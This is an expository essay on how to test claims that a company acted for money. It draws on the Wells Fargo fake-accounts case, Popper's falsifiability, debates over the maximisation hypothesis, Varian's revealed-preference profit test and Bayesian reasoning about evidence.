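# Testing claims that a company acted for money: falsifiability and evidence against an incentive theory

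## What a motive-based explanation claims and what could refute it

A motive-based explanation accounts for a decision by what the decision-maker wanted to get from it. For companies, the motive people name is usually money. An incentive theory is a motive-based explanation which claims that a decision, or a class of decisions, came about mainly because of the financial gain it brought to those who made it. The payoff is that gain, such as this year's profit, a higher share price or an executive's bonus. Some incentive theories make predictions that could fail, but others fit whatever the company does, so evidence can't test them.

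The case of the American bank Wells Fargo is an ordinary example of a motive-based explanation. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, fined the bank $100 million because its employees had secretly opened deposit and credit card accounts in customers' names. The bank itself counted more than two million accounts that customers may not have authorised, according to the regulator's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million*. Employees had moved money out of customers' real accounts to fund the new ones, and customers often had to pay fees as a result. The regulator blamed sales targets and pay incentives, which amounts to saying that the employees did it for money.

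### Three claims in one sentence

That short version conflates three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that someone stood to gain financially from the fake accounts. A copy of the pay scheme is enough to establish this, and someone stands to gain financially from nearly everything a company does. A stronger claim is that the people deciding gave this incentive some weight. The strongest is that money was the primary driver, meaning that without the financial motive the decision would have been different, even if the other motives had stayed the same. Only this third claim implies anything about what would have happened without the financial motive.

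Courts have had to make similar distinctions. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a U.S. Supreme Court case about employers who had fired workers for being gay or transgender, Justice Neil Gorsuch described the traditional "but-for" test of causation as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". To apply the test to a profit motive, we can imagine the same executives with the same beliefs and the same other aims, but without the payoff. If they would have made the same decision, money was not the primary driver. Gorsuch contrasted this test with a more forgiving standard that Congress added to employment law in 1991, under which a worker need only show that a forbidden consideration was a "motivating factor", even if it made no difference to the result. Claiming only that money influenced a decision is roughly like meeting this weaker standard.

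Under the but-for test, one decision can have several causes. Gorsuch's example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. The crash would not have happened if either driver had not made their mistake. Proving that money was a primary driver therefore doesn't rule out vanity or habit as another, and "primarily", in this counterfactual sense, does not mean "more than anything else". (Congress has sometimes written "primarily because of" into a statute to require that a factor be the main cause, which the but-for test does not require.) The test can also miss motives that mattered when each was sufficient alone. Suppose directors close a factory that is both unprofitable and dangerous, and would have closed it for either reason alone. Neither motive passes the test, because the factory would still have closed without it. Both money and danger influenced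 the decision, but neither was a primary driver in this sense.

People easily assume that an incentive influenced behavior because it existed, and they may do so more easily when judging others than themselves. Adam Mastroianni, on his blog Experimental History, describes a small 1998 study in which 63% of undergraduates said they would give blood for free and 73% said they would for $15, a difference that was not statistically significant. They guessed that 32% of their peers would give blood for free and 62% would for $15. A larger replication found almost the same pattern. But the question was hypothetical, and only about 3% of people actually donate, so the students may have overstated their own willingness as much as they misjudged their peers.

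### Whose money

The word "they" is as ambiguous as "for the money". In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), the economists Jensen and Meckling warned against thinking about organisations "as if they were persons with motivations and intentions". They describe a firm as a legal fiction at the centre of a web of contracts among people who want different things. Its "behaviour" resembles that of a market because it results from conflicting aims settling into some balance.

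Jensen and Meckling's central case is a manager who owns part of the business. If he owned all of it, spending a dollar of the firm's money on a more comfortable office would cost him a dollar. Once he has sold 5% of the shares to outsiders, it costs him 95 cents, and he pays less for such comforts as his stake shrinks. He also has less reason to work at finding profitable new ventures, which Jensen and Meckling thought was probably the more important conflict. Outside owners can monitor him and write his contract carefully, but both cost money, and his interests will still differ somewhat from theirs. "The managers did it for the money" and "the company did it for the profit" can therefore be rival explanations of the same decision.

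People at different levels of Wells Fargo had different payoffs. The bank's independent directors commissioned an investigation and published the results in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Among branch employees who had broken the rules, the most common explanation was sales pressure, and many employees feared that missing a target would get them fired or draw criticism that would stall their careers. Employees mentioned pay incentives less often, though the investigators thought these had contributed. Fear of losing a wage is also a financial motive, but it is a different payoff from a bonus. The heads of the Community Bank, the retail division, wanted sales to keep growing and were reluctant to do anything they believed might hurt the division's results. The chief executive, John Stumpf, had championed the sales model for years and, in the investigators' judgement, refused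 to believe that it was seriously impaired. Shareholders were left with a bank that owed $185 million in penalties to three public authorities, and the directors cut or took back more than $180 million of senior leaders' pay.

Anyone who offers an incentive theory of "the bank" has to say which of these payoffs they mean, because that determines what would count against the theory. If employees with no bonus at stake had opened just as many fake accounts, that would count against a theory about branch bonuses but not against one about the division heads' pay.

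### Conscious aim and selection

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that profit can shape what companies do even when it is nobody's motive. Firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or luck produced the result. He asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might wrongly credit them with foresight.

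Long success does not prove good judgement either. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has prospered for a century may have been lucky in the same way, and nobody can tell without knowing how many companies started.

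Alchian's most useful case for testing motives concerns wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. They may all be telling the truth. Firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than their competitors and a better chance of surviving, so after some years the average firm uses less labour, as a theory of profit-seeking would have predicted. Alchian concluded that motivation and foresight are sufficient but not necessary for such a pattern, though he did not deny that businesspeople have purposes.

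If managers consciously aim at profit, the same firm should change its conduct when the payoff changes. Under selection, the mix of firms changes, but no individual firm has to change its conduct. The profitability of a practice is therefore weak evidence that anyone adopted it for profit, and an executive's sincere denial is weak evidence against profit explaining why the practice spread. Selection needs a varied population of firms and time to act on it, so it does little to explain a single decision by a single board.

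Selection can also work inside a company. In Mastroianni's reading of the Wells Fargo case, the bank fired employees who refused or complained, which left those willing to open the accounts. A workforce can become steadily more compliant this way without anyone in it being corrupted. Theories of conscious aim include the amoral calculator, a manager who knowingly does wrong whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, but selection can produce much the same conduct without such a manager.

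### What a theory has to forbid

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, whose lecture *Science* (1962) recalls his early unease with the psychological theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. In his example, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian would say that the first man suffers from repression and the second has achieved sublimation, the redirection of an impulse to a higher end. An Adlerian would say that both suffer from feelings of inferiority, so the first needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory would fail to fit. Admirers saw this as the theories' great strength, but he came to see it as their weakness,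 because a theory that would fit the opposite behaviour equally well isn't supported by the behaviour that occurred.

He contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place in photographs taken during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition looked for the shift in 1919 and found it. If the plates had shown no shift, they would have refuted the theory.

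Incentive theories can end up in Adler's position. If a company keeps a risky product on sale, a theorist can cite the revenue. If another company withdraws the same product at a loss, the theorist can cite the reputation that will bring revenue later. Either explanation may be right in its own case, but the theory becomes unfalsifiable when the theorist has one ready for every case, or stretches "gain" to include anything a person could want, as some versions of utility maximisation do.

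Popper's remedy was that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". For Wells Fargo, one might have predicted that if sales targets caused the unwanted accounts, the quality of new accounts would fall as the targets became harder to meet. The Wells Fargo investigators' consultants measured something close to this, the share of new accounts in which customers had deposited more than a trivial sum. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, and by 2016, after the growth in targets had slowed, it was above 95%. Had the share stayed flat, that would have counted against the theory. The test is still weaker than Eddington's, because the investigators chose their measure after the scandal had broken.

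Philosophers have disputed both Popper's example and his criterion. Adolf Grünbaum, in an interview with Simply Charly, said that Freud's theory is demonstrably falsifiable and that falsifiability is far too weak a test of science, since the claim that the moon is made of green cheese passes it. Both objections also apply to incentive theories about companies. A critic who cannot think of a test for such a theory has not shown that none exists, and a falsifiable theory may still be false. Popper did not consider irrefutable theories worthless, and he thought Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, but irrefutable theories cannot claim support from evidence.

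### The assumptions that come with a motive

A motive yields a prediction only when combined with an assumption about beliefs. An executive who wants a higher share price will choose the option she thinks will raise it, so predicting her choice requires an auxiliary assumption about what she knew and expected, and perhaps another about her taste for risk. Alchian pointed out that the goal of maximising profit does not determine which option to choose when one has a higher average return and the other has a narrower spread of outcomes.

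The incentive theory and its auxiliary assumptions together imply the prediction. If the prediction turns out false, then the theory, at least one of the assumptions, or both must be false, but the failed prediction does not show which. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts.

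One theory is that Wells Fargo's directors put the share price ahead of the customers. This seems to predict that they would keep the sales goals until outsiders forced them to change, and the bank did keep the goals until September 2016. But the prediction depends on the directors having known how bad the sales practices were. According to the Wells Fargo investigators, nobody presented sales practices to the board as a noteworthy risk until 2014, and managers reported in early 2015 that their corrective action was working. The investigators also found that the directors learned only from the September 2016 settlements that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees. If that is accurate, greedy and conscientious directors might have acted in much the same way, so the delay is weak evidence about their motives.

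A defender can always save a theory by changing A, and sometimes that is the right thing to do. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and the search led to Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by proposing an inner planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the anomaly. Both proposals were respectable because astronomers could check them with a telescope. Popper objected to assumptions that serve only to save the theory, and he accused Marx's followers of reinterpreting failed predictions until nothing could refute them. In a company, board minutes and dated emails can show whether the directors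 had read the figures that an incentive theory assumes they read.

### Rivals that predict the same thing

Testing an incentive theory also requires a stated rival explanation of the same decision. "They did it for the money" sounds convincing on its own, but often less so beside "they did not know" or "they had always done it that way". Sometimes the two explanations predict the same observations, so data of that kind cannot distinguish them. This is called observational equivalence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a version of the problem with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper cannot have bought six oranges, but the total is consistent with both one orange and eight apples, and two oranges and six apples.

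At Wells Fargo, allegations of sales misconduct peaked in the last quarter of 2013 and then fell steadily. They may have fallen because the growth in sales goals had slowed, which is the incentive theory, or because the bank assigned more people to police the practices after a newspaper exposed them in Los Angeles. Both changes came at about the same time, so the decline fits either explanation.

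The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki notes that new evidence has eventually settled many such ties, and cites the long rivalry between the particle and wave theories of light. Here, the useful evidence would come from a region where targets eased while supervision stayed the same, or the reverse. How far such a finding should change anyone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

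### A motive for speaking and the truth of what is said

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim false because of where it came from. With companies, this usually means treating a claim as refuted because the speaker gains if people believe it. Popper had met the fallacy among his Viennese friends, who attributed disbelief in Marx to class interest and disbelief in Freud to unanalysed repressions. He also suggested an older example in Galileo, who rejected the correct theory that the moon causes the tides, probably because it came from astrology.

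The directors of Wells Fargo had an obvious interest in the finding that managers had withheld information from them, and they published it while people identifying themselves as shareholders were demanding litigation. If the directors would have said this whether or not it was true, their word alone is weak evidence. But their interest does not show that they already had the information. The evidence on that question is in the minutes, the emails and the managers' reports to the board, and the directors' lawyers searched more than 35 million documents and interviewed 100 people. The directors' interest could not change what the managers had written in 2015, but it might have affected which documents the directors chose to describe, which is a good reason to want to see the rest.

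## When a profit theory is compatible with any behaviour

Much of economics assumes that people and firms maximise something, and economists have argued for decades about whether any evidence could show that they don't. In *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, Hodgson (2012) distinguished two versions of this assumption that its supporters and critics both tend to confuse. In the first, people maximise a stated payoff, such as the money on offer in an experiment. In the second, they maximise utility, which is how well an outcome satisfies their preferences, whatever those are. Hodgson concluded that experiments have refuted the payoff version, but that no observation could refute the utility version.

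Some of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Somebody who wanted only money would accept even the smallest offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer no more. But players often reject small offers and propose larger ones, and how they play varies from one culture to another. In other experiments, some people chose a guaranteed $10 over a 2% chance of $1,000, although the gamble pays $20 on average.

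Both results are easy to reconcile with the claim that people maximise utility. The player who turned down a low offer may have enjoyed punishing the proposer more than she would have enjoyed the money, and the person who took the $10 may dislike risk. Hodgson pointed out that one could even suppose people enjoy losing. We can't observe utility directly, so we can't show that the extra satisfaction wasn't there.

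The experiments refute the claim that everyone always maximises money, but a particular board may still have done so on a particular day. Some economists, including Ken Binmore, maintain that people come close to maximising money when the stakes are high and they have had time to learn the game. Many company decisions fit those conditions better than an hour in a laboratory does. An incentive theory about money may therefore be true of a given company, and evidence can count against it.

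### "There is something they maximise"

In 1981 the economist Lawrence Boland argued that the maximisation assumption cannot be refuted because of its logical form. Boland (1992) restated the argument in *Principles of Economics*, giving the proper form of the assumption as "For all decision-makers there is something they maximize." Nobody can prove this of "all" decision-makers, because nobody can examine every one. It can't be refuted either, because the "something" is left unspecified. A critic who claims to have found a consumer who maximises nothing would have to rule out everything the consumer might be maximising.

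On Boland's account, people may not maximise anything, but we could never find that out by watching them. He did not conclude that the assumption that they do is true, let alone true by definition, like "I am here or I am not here". He added that economists have chosen not to question the assumption. They try to find a maximising explanation for whatever they observe, and if they can't find one, they fault the economist rather than the assumption.

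The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin thought the logic was wrong, and concluded in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* (1986) that a claim of Boland's form can be falsifiable. Suppose a shopper picks an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum, and a plum over an apple, and definitely prefers her choice each time. If she were maximising anything, we could give each fruit a number for how much of that thing it offers, and her choice would always have the higher number. The apple's number would then have to be higher than the pear's, the pear's higher than the plum's, and the plum's higher than the apple's, which is impossible. This contradiction rules out every possible aim at once, so nobody has to search an endless list of them.

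Mongin also discussed an example from Herbert Simon that is useful well outside this debate. Suppose someone claims that there is one number k such that y = kx in every observation. If x is 2 and y is 6, k must be 3, and a second observation in which x is 4 and y is 20 refutes the claim. If the word order is reversed, the claim becomes that for every observation there is some k such that y = kx. Then k is 3 in the first observation and 5 in the second, and no further observation can refute the claim as long as x is never zero.

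"It's always about the money" can mean that one payoff explains all of a company's decisions, or that each decision has some payoff that explains it. The first claim could be refuted by two decisions that work against each other, while the second is almost impossible to refute. Because people use the same words for both, they can switch from one claim to the other without noticing.

Boland later granted that the assumption may become refutable once someone completes it, for example by requiring the preferences to be free of cycles. This narrowed the disagreement considerably but did not end it. In *The Falsifiability of the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis*, Boylan and O'Gorman (1987) rejected both Boland's classification of the assumption and Mongin's claim that it is falsifiable under that classification.

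Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, agreed with Boland's conclusion but not with his reasons. They imagined a theory that everyone who grows up outside a clinic is exposed in infancy to some air pollutant that makes them completely bald by 25. The theory has the "all" and "some" form that Boland described, yet any 30-year-old with hair who grew up outside a clinic would refute it. They also discussed a reply by the economist Bruce Caldwell, who had compared the maximisation assumption to saying that people maximise "glitch" when nobody knows what glitch is. They answered that we could still check whether people pursue glitch consistently.

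Whether choices look inconsistent depends on how an observer describes the options. A party guest might take an apple when the tray holds several apples and several oranges, but an orange when only one apple is left. These choices look inconsistent if the observer overlooks that taking the last apple is rude, which makes it a different option from taking one of many. An observer who doesn't control the surroundings can never rule out such a difference, so a defender of the theory can always redescribe the options to remove the inconsistency.

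Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledged that this is an instance of the Duhem–Quine problem, in which a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong. The problem is less damaging in practice than in logic, because a redescription usually implies new predictions. For example, if the guest left the last apple out of politeness, he should take it when nobody is looking.

### Motives that explain every act

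The economist Amartya Sen, whom Hodgson quotes, objected instead that explaining a choice by a preference is circular if the choice is our only evidence for the preference. "They must have expected to profit from it, or they wouldn't have done it" is circular in the same way. Breaking the circle requires evidence of the expected profit that does not depend on the decision, such as a sales forecast or a bonus contract that predates it.

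An older form of the problem is psychological egoism, the philosophical doctrine that every human action is ultimately selfish. Joel Feinberg's *Psychological Egoism*, an essay written for students in 1958, criticises the doctrine using a story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all men act from selfishness when he saw some piglets about to drown. He stopped the coach and pulled them out. When the passenger asked where the selfishness had been, Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there.

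Feinberg's answer was that Lincoln could only have been troubled by the piglets' deaths if he already cared about something other than himself. The peace of mind was a result of getting what he wanted, and what he wanted was for the piglets to live. Nor does it help the egoist that people always act on their own desires. Whose desire it is tells us nothing about what the desire is for. (The psychologist Daniel Batson later ran experiments to find out whether people help for the sake of others or to relieve their own distress.)

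Feinberg also asked what the egoist would accept as an unselfish act. If nothing would qualify, "selfish" has come to mean something like "voluntary", and we need a new pair of words to distinguish the man who rescues piglets from the man who steals them. "Gain" is stretched in the same way when a critic applies it to a board's satisfaction at having funded a hospital. The board may have felt satisfied, but "they did it for gain" could then be true whether or not money had anything to do with the decision.

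Some defenders of self-interest use a similarly broad notion. In *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, Felin and Foss (2008) argued that self-interest, "rightly understood", hardly precludes cooperation, trust or any other virtue. Hodgson thought a later version of this claim exposed the assumption's weakness, since an assumption that is consistent with everything describes little. This is a bit hard on Felin and Foss, who were answering scholars who blamed economics for making managers selfish. For that purpose, they only needed to show that self-interested people can cooperate. But someone who defends self-interest this way can't also cite cooperation as evidence for it.

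### A version that prices can refute

Economists can test maximisation without asking people about their motives, using a method called revealed preference that goes back to Paul Samuelson in the 1930s. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have had another for less, she reveals that she prefers the basket she bought. If she later buys the other basket when the original one is cheaper, her choices conflict. Longer loops conflict too, such as preferring an apple to a pear, the pear to a plum, and the plum to the apple.

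In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that these loops are the only thing to check for. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, if a record of prices and purchases contains no such loop, some utility function on which the shopper is always better off with more of everything would have led her to make exactly those purchases. If the record contains a loop, no such function exists. Without the condition that more is better, every possible record would pass, because a shopper who didn't care what she got might buy anything.

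Firms are easier to test than shoppers because profit, unlike utility, appears in accounts. *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis* (Varian, 1984) shows how to check whether a firm's record is consistent with profit maximisation without assuming much about its technology. A firm's plan for a year is the set of quantities it bought and sold. To pass the test, each year's plan must earn at least as much at that year's prices as any other plan in the record would have. If π(t, s) is the profit from year s's plan at year t's prices, the condition is π(t, t) ≥ π(t, s) for every pair of years.

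Suppose a firm sells its output at 10 per unit in each of two years. In year 1, its input costs 4 per unit, and it makes 10 units of output from 10 units of input. In year 2, the input costs 8 per unit, and the firm makes 12 units of output from 16 units of input.

| | Year 1's plan (10 from 10) | Year 2's plan (12 from 16) |
|---|---|---|
| At year 1's prices | 100 − 40 = 60 | 120 − 64 = 56 |
| At year 2's prices | 100 − 80 = 20 | 120 − 128 = −8 |

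The firm passes in year 1, when its plan earned 60 and its year 2 plan would have earned 56. It fails in year 2, when it lost 8, because the plan it had already carried out in year 1 would have earned 20, which is 28 more. The loss alone would prove little, since a firm can lose money while doing the best it can.

Adding the conditions for the two years gives a simpler rule. The profits the firm actually made, 60 and −8, must total at least as much as the profits it would have made by swapping the two years' plans, 56 and 20. The actual profits total 52, which is less than the 76 from swapping, so the firm breaks the rule. The rule also implies that when only the price of an input has risen, a profit-maximising firm will not use more of it, but our firm went from 10 units to 16 when the price doubled.

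A defender of the profit theory can still blame an auxiliary assumption, but the figures show how much each excuse would have to explain:

- **The old plan was no longer available.** A contract might have obliged the firm to pay for 16 units of input whatever it made. If it couldn't resell any, its choice was between losing 8 and losing 28, and it chose correctly.
- **The manager did not know the prices.** Overlooking the rise in the input's price is no excuse, because at the old price the old plan was still better. The manager would have had to expect the input to cost 3.33 or less, or the output to sell for at least 24 with the input at 8.
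- **Small orders cost more.** This would work only if the supplier charged at least 10.80 a unit for an order of 10.
- **The loss bought something for later years**, such as new customers. It would have to be worth at least 28 in today's money.
- **The records are wrong**, or leave out something else that the firm sold.

Learning, a common excuse for failing to maximize profit, does not explain the firm's behaviour in this example. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, noted that if firms keep failing because a later plan would have been better in an earlier year, they may not yet have known how to carry out that plan. Here the better plan is the older one, so the firm already knew how to carry it out.

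Another possibility is that someone at the firm was pursuing a different payoff. Revenue rose from 100 to 120, which would suit a sales manager on commission. The data count against the theory that the firm maximised its owners' profit, but not against the theory that a manager maximised his bonus.

Varian thought a firm should not fail the test for narrowly missing the maximum profit, since hardly any firm reaches it exactly. He proposed measuring the profit the firm gave up, usually as a percentage of the profit it made, and suggested 5% as a reasonable threshold. That percentage is meaningless for a firm that made a loss, but giving up 28 in profit is a lot for a firm with revenue of 120.

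A firm can pass the test without having maximised profit. Passing shows only that its choices would have been the most profitable under some possible technology, and the firm's actual technology may be different. The record may also be too short to reveal a departure from profit maximisation. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a shopper whose ten recorded trips contain no conflict to a student who guesses on a ten-question multiple-choice exam and may pass by luck. They show that longer records can guarantee a given chance of detecting a real departure from the model, but calculating the necessary length requires knowing how sharply demand responds to prices, which researchers often don't know. A record of a single year always passes because there is no other plan to compare it with. Likewise, an incentive theory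 about one famous decision can't fail this kind of test until someone finds a second decision to compare with the first.

### How an incentive theory stops making predictions

Varian's test works because he specified in advance the payoff (profit), who received it (the firm) and when (the same year). Once these are fixed, an incentive theory implies that the decision-maker will choose the option that brings that beneficiary the most of that payoff by that date. If the theorist specifies them only after seeing the decision, the theory rules out only options that would not have been best for anyone, on any measure, over any period, and in a large company there may be no such options.

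If a theorist hasn't specified which payoff the company was seeking, they can explain the sale of a risky product by revenue and its withdrawal by reputation, so neither decision supports the theory.

A profit theory can also fit any behaviour if the theorist is free to change who benefits. If a decision cost the shareholders money, the theorist can say that the executives gained. If the executives lost their bonuses too, the theorist can say that they were protecting their careers. Such a change is sometimes correct, as the different payoffs at Wells Fargo showed, but it needs evidence other than the failure of the earlier version, such as pay contracts or employees' accounts of what they feared.

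Even a precise profit theory can predict the same behaviour as a rival theory, a problem called observational equivalence. A food company that finds glass in its jars will recall them whether it cares about its customers or fears lawsuits. Its choice would be better evidence of its motive if the recall cost far more than any likely lawsuit and the fault would probably never come to light.

The last way a profit theory can stop making predictions is for its defenders to treat contrary evidence as concealment. If executives admit that they acted for money, the defenders count that as confirmation, and if executives deny it, the defenders say they would deny it either way. If the files don't mention profit, the defenders assume the executives knew better than to write it down. Egoists made a similar move when they argued that people who think they are acting unselfishly are deceiving themselves.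 Feinberg replied that people sometimes deceive themselves about their motives, but it doesn't follow that they always do.

Executives sometimes hide things, so a claim of concealment is worth considering, but it needs its own evidence, such as gaps in the email archive or instructions to discuss a subject only by phone. If finding a memo about money would have supported the theory, a thorough search that finds none must count at least slightly against it.

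### The appeal to long-run profit

It is often reasonable to leave a profit theory's time horizon open, because companies spend money now, on research for example, to earn more later. Someone who appeals to long-run profit argues that a decision that lost money was still made for money, because it would pay off later through reputation or goodwill. Without a limit on how much later, they can say this about any loss.

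In 1987 the American drug company Merck promised to give away its drug for river blindness, a tropical parasitic disease, to everyone who needed it for as long as they needed it. The patients could not have paid. In their management book *Built to Last* (1994), Jim Collins and Jerry Porras report that Merck's chief executive, Roy Vagelos, explained the decision by saying that abandoning the drug could have demoralised Merck's scientists. He also recalled that Merck had brought the antibiotic streptomycin to Japan after the Second World War without making money on it, and said it was no accident that Merck had become the largest American drug company there.

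His explanation fits a profit motive, but it fits a charitable one about as well. The success in Japan came decades after the streptomycin, and it is hard to believe anyone could have forecast it. A chief executive who gives away shareholders' property also has reason to offer them a commercial argument, whatever his motive. An executive acting out of kindness may therefore need to talk about profit, though we more often suspect companies of hiding greed behind talk of kindness.

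The claim that a company gave up money now for long-run profit becomes testable when the person making it says how much should come back, how, and by when. If a company's investors expect a return of 10% a year, giving up $10 million today makes financial sense only if it brings in about $26 million ten years from now (10 × 1.1¹⁰). Someone who thinks the company did it for its reputation should be able to say who would spend that $26 million and why they wouldn't have spent it otherwise.

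If a company gives to charity for the sake of its reputation, it should publicise its gifts, favour causes that its customers or recruits will notice, and give less when it is about to leave a market. Anonymous giving, or generosity from a firm that is closing down, would count against the theory. Checking for these patterns would test the theory, though not decisively, since a board with charitable motives may also like publicity.

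### In defence of an untestable core

Many philosophers of science would say that every science has some unfalsifiable assumptions, so having one is not necessarily a defect. Hodgson, who considers utility maximisation a poor explanation, agrees that science needs the assumption that every event has a cause, even though no observation could refute it.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos built a theory of science around this point in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He described a research programme as having a hard core of assumptions that its members agree not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. Newton's laws were a hard core, and the number of planets belonged to the belt. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these succeed, as happened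 with Neptune. He called it degenerating if the adjustments only explain facts that were already known. On this view, we should judge "people maximise something" by the record of the models built on it, rather than by whether it is testable.

Gary Becker, who applied economics to crime, marriage and addiction, was the most ambitious builder of such models. In *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* (1976) he assumed that people's basic preferences stay the same over time, because an economist who may say that tastes have changed can explain any surprise. Fixing preferences in advance is the opposite of choosing the payoff afterwards. Hodgson objects that Becker's predictions come from such additional assumptions and not from maximisation itself. But physics is similar, since Newton's laws predict no orbit until someone supplies the masses and positions.

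Becker's work on smoking made a prediction that could have failed. If smokers look ahead, those who expect cigarettes to cost more next year should smoke less now, because smoking now makes it harder to cut down later. Smokers who think only about today should not react until the price has risen. Becker, Michael Grossman and Kevin Murphy found the forward-looking pattern in American cigarette sales in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1994). But when Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the same method to other goods in *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004), milk looked addictive too. Statistical features of the sales figures could produce the pattern without any addiction, so the cigarette result was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

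In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), the political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro argued that scholars who explained politics by people's pursuit of their own aims had produced many elegant models but few predictions that survived testing. Often the scholars began with a known fact and worked backwards to preferences that would produce it. Defenders of the approach could reply that starting with a known fact is acceptable as long as the finished model goes on to predict something else. Green and Shapiro complained that the models often made no such prediction, or made one too vague to fail.

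Voting was one of their main examples. Suppose that a citizen would gain $10,000 if her candidate won, and that her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Her vote is then worth a tenth of a cent to her, which is too little to justify the walk to the polling station, yet millions of people vote. In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook had dealt with this by counting the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a benefit of voting. If we infer that satisfaction from the fact that someone voted, the explanation is circular in the way Sen described. Riker and Ordeshook instead measured the sense of duty with survey questions, and found that people who had more of it voted more often. But if duty explains most voting, self-interest has little left to explain.

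Bernard Grofman had offered a different defence in a 1993 essay, *Is Turnout the Paradox That Ate Rational Choice Theory?* He thought the theory should be used to predict when turnout will rise or fall, and that it was a mistake to use it to explain why people vote at all. For instance, it predicts that more people will vote when the race is close or when voting takes less effort. These predictions can fail, but the one about close races doesn't separate the explanations very well, because parties also work harder to get people to the polls in those races.

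Another of the replies, Dennis Chong's *Rational Choice Theory's Mysterious Rivals* (1995), criticised Green and Shapiro for offering no alternative theory. Boland had similarly argued that economists would lose interest in maximisation only when someone built a model without it that fitted the data better. A discipline can sensibly keep using an assumption while it looks for a better one, but the lack of an alternative is a poor reason to believe that a particular board acted for money, since we can always leave the question of its motives open.

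## How strongly a single fact counts for or against a motive

A fact favours one explanation over another if it was more likely to occur under that explanation. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of its rival. If there is an 80% chance that a company acted for profit and a 20% chance that it acted for some other stated reason, the odds are 4 to 1. The rule is:

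odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with H₁ for the incentive theory, H₂ for the rival and E for the observation:

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)]

Suppose some executives sold shares a week before they recalled a product, and they had delayed the recall either for money or because they were still investigating the fault. If the sale was three times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, then even odds become 3 to 1, and the probability of the money theory rises from 50% to 75%. If people at that company sell shares at that time every year, the sale was about as likely under either explanation, and the odds should hardly change.

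The likelihood ratio depends on which rival explanation we choose. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, illustrate this with a murder suspect whose glove is found at the scene. The glove is strong evidence against him if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is his bitter former spouse, who could have taken the glove and left it there. "He didn't do it" covers both possibilities, and "It wasn't about the money" covers every other motive, so nobody can say how likely the evidence would be if either claim were true.

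### Evidence has to be able to count both ways

The rule about a missing memo holds for evidence of any kind: if seeing it would support a theory, not seeing it must count against the theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, called this *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in a 2007 essay of that name. The formula is:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Our confidence in a theory before we look for a piece of evidence must equal the average of our confidence after finding it and after not finding it, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose we are 50% confident that a company acted for money, and we think there is a 20% chance of finding a memo in its files that would raise our confidence to 90%. Failing to find the memo must then lower our confidence to 40%, because 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50. In general, when we are unlikely to find evidence that would greatly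 strengthen a theory, not finding it should weaken the theory only a little.

Yudkowsky's example of people ignoring the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The courts treated a bad life as proof of the accused's guilt, but they treated a good life as proof too, because they held that witches try to seem virtuous. Someone who saw only one trial might have found the reasoning plausible, but Spee had seen enough trials to know that every answer led to the same verdict.

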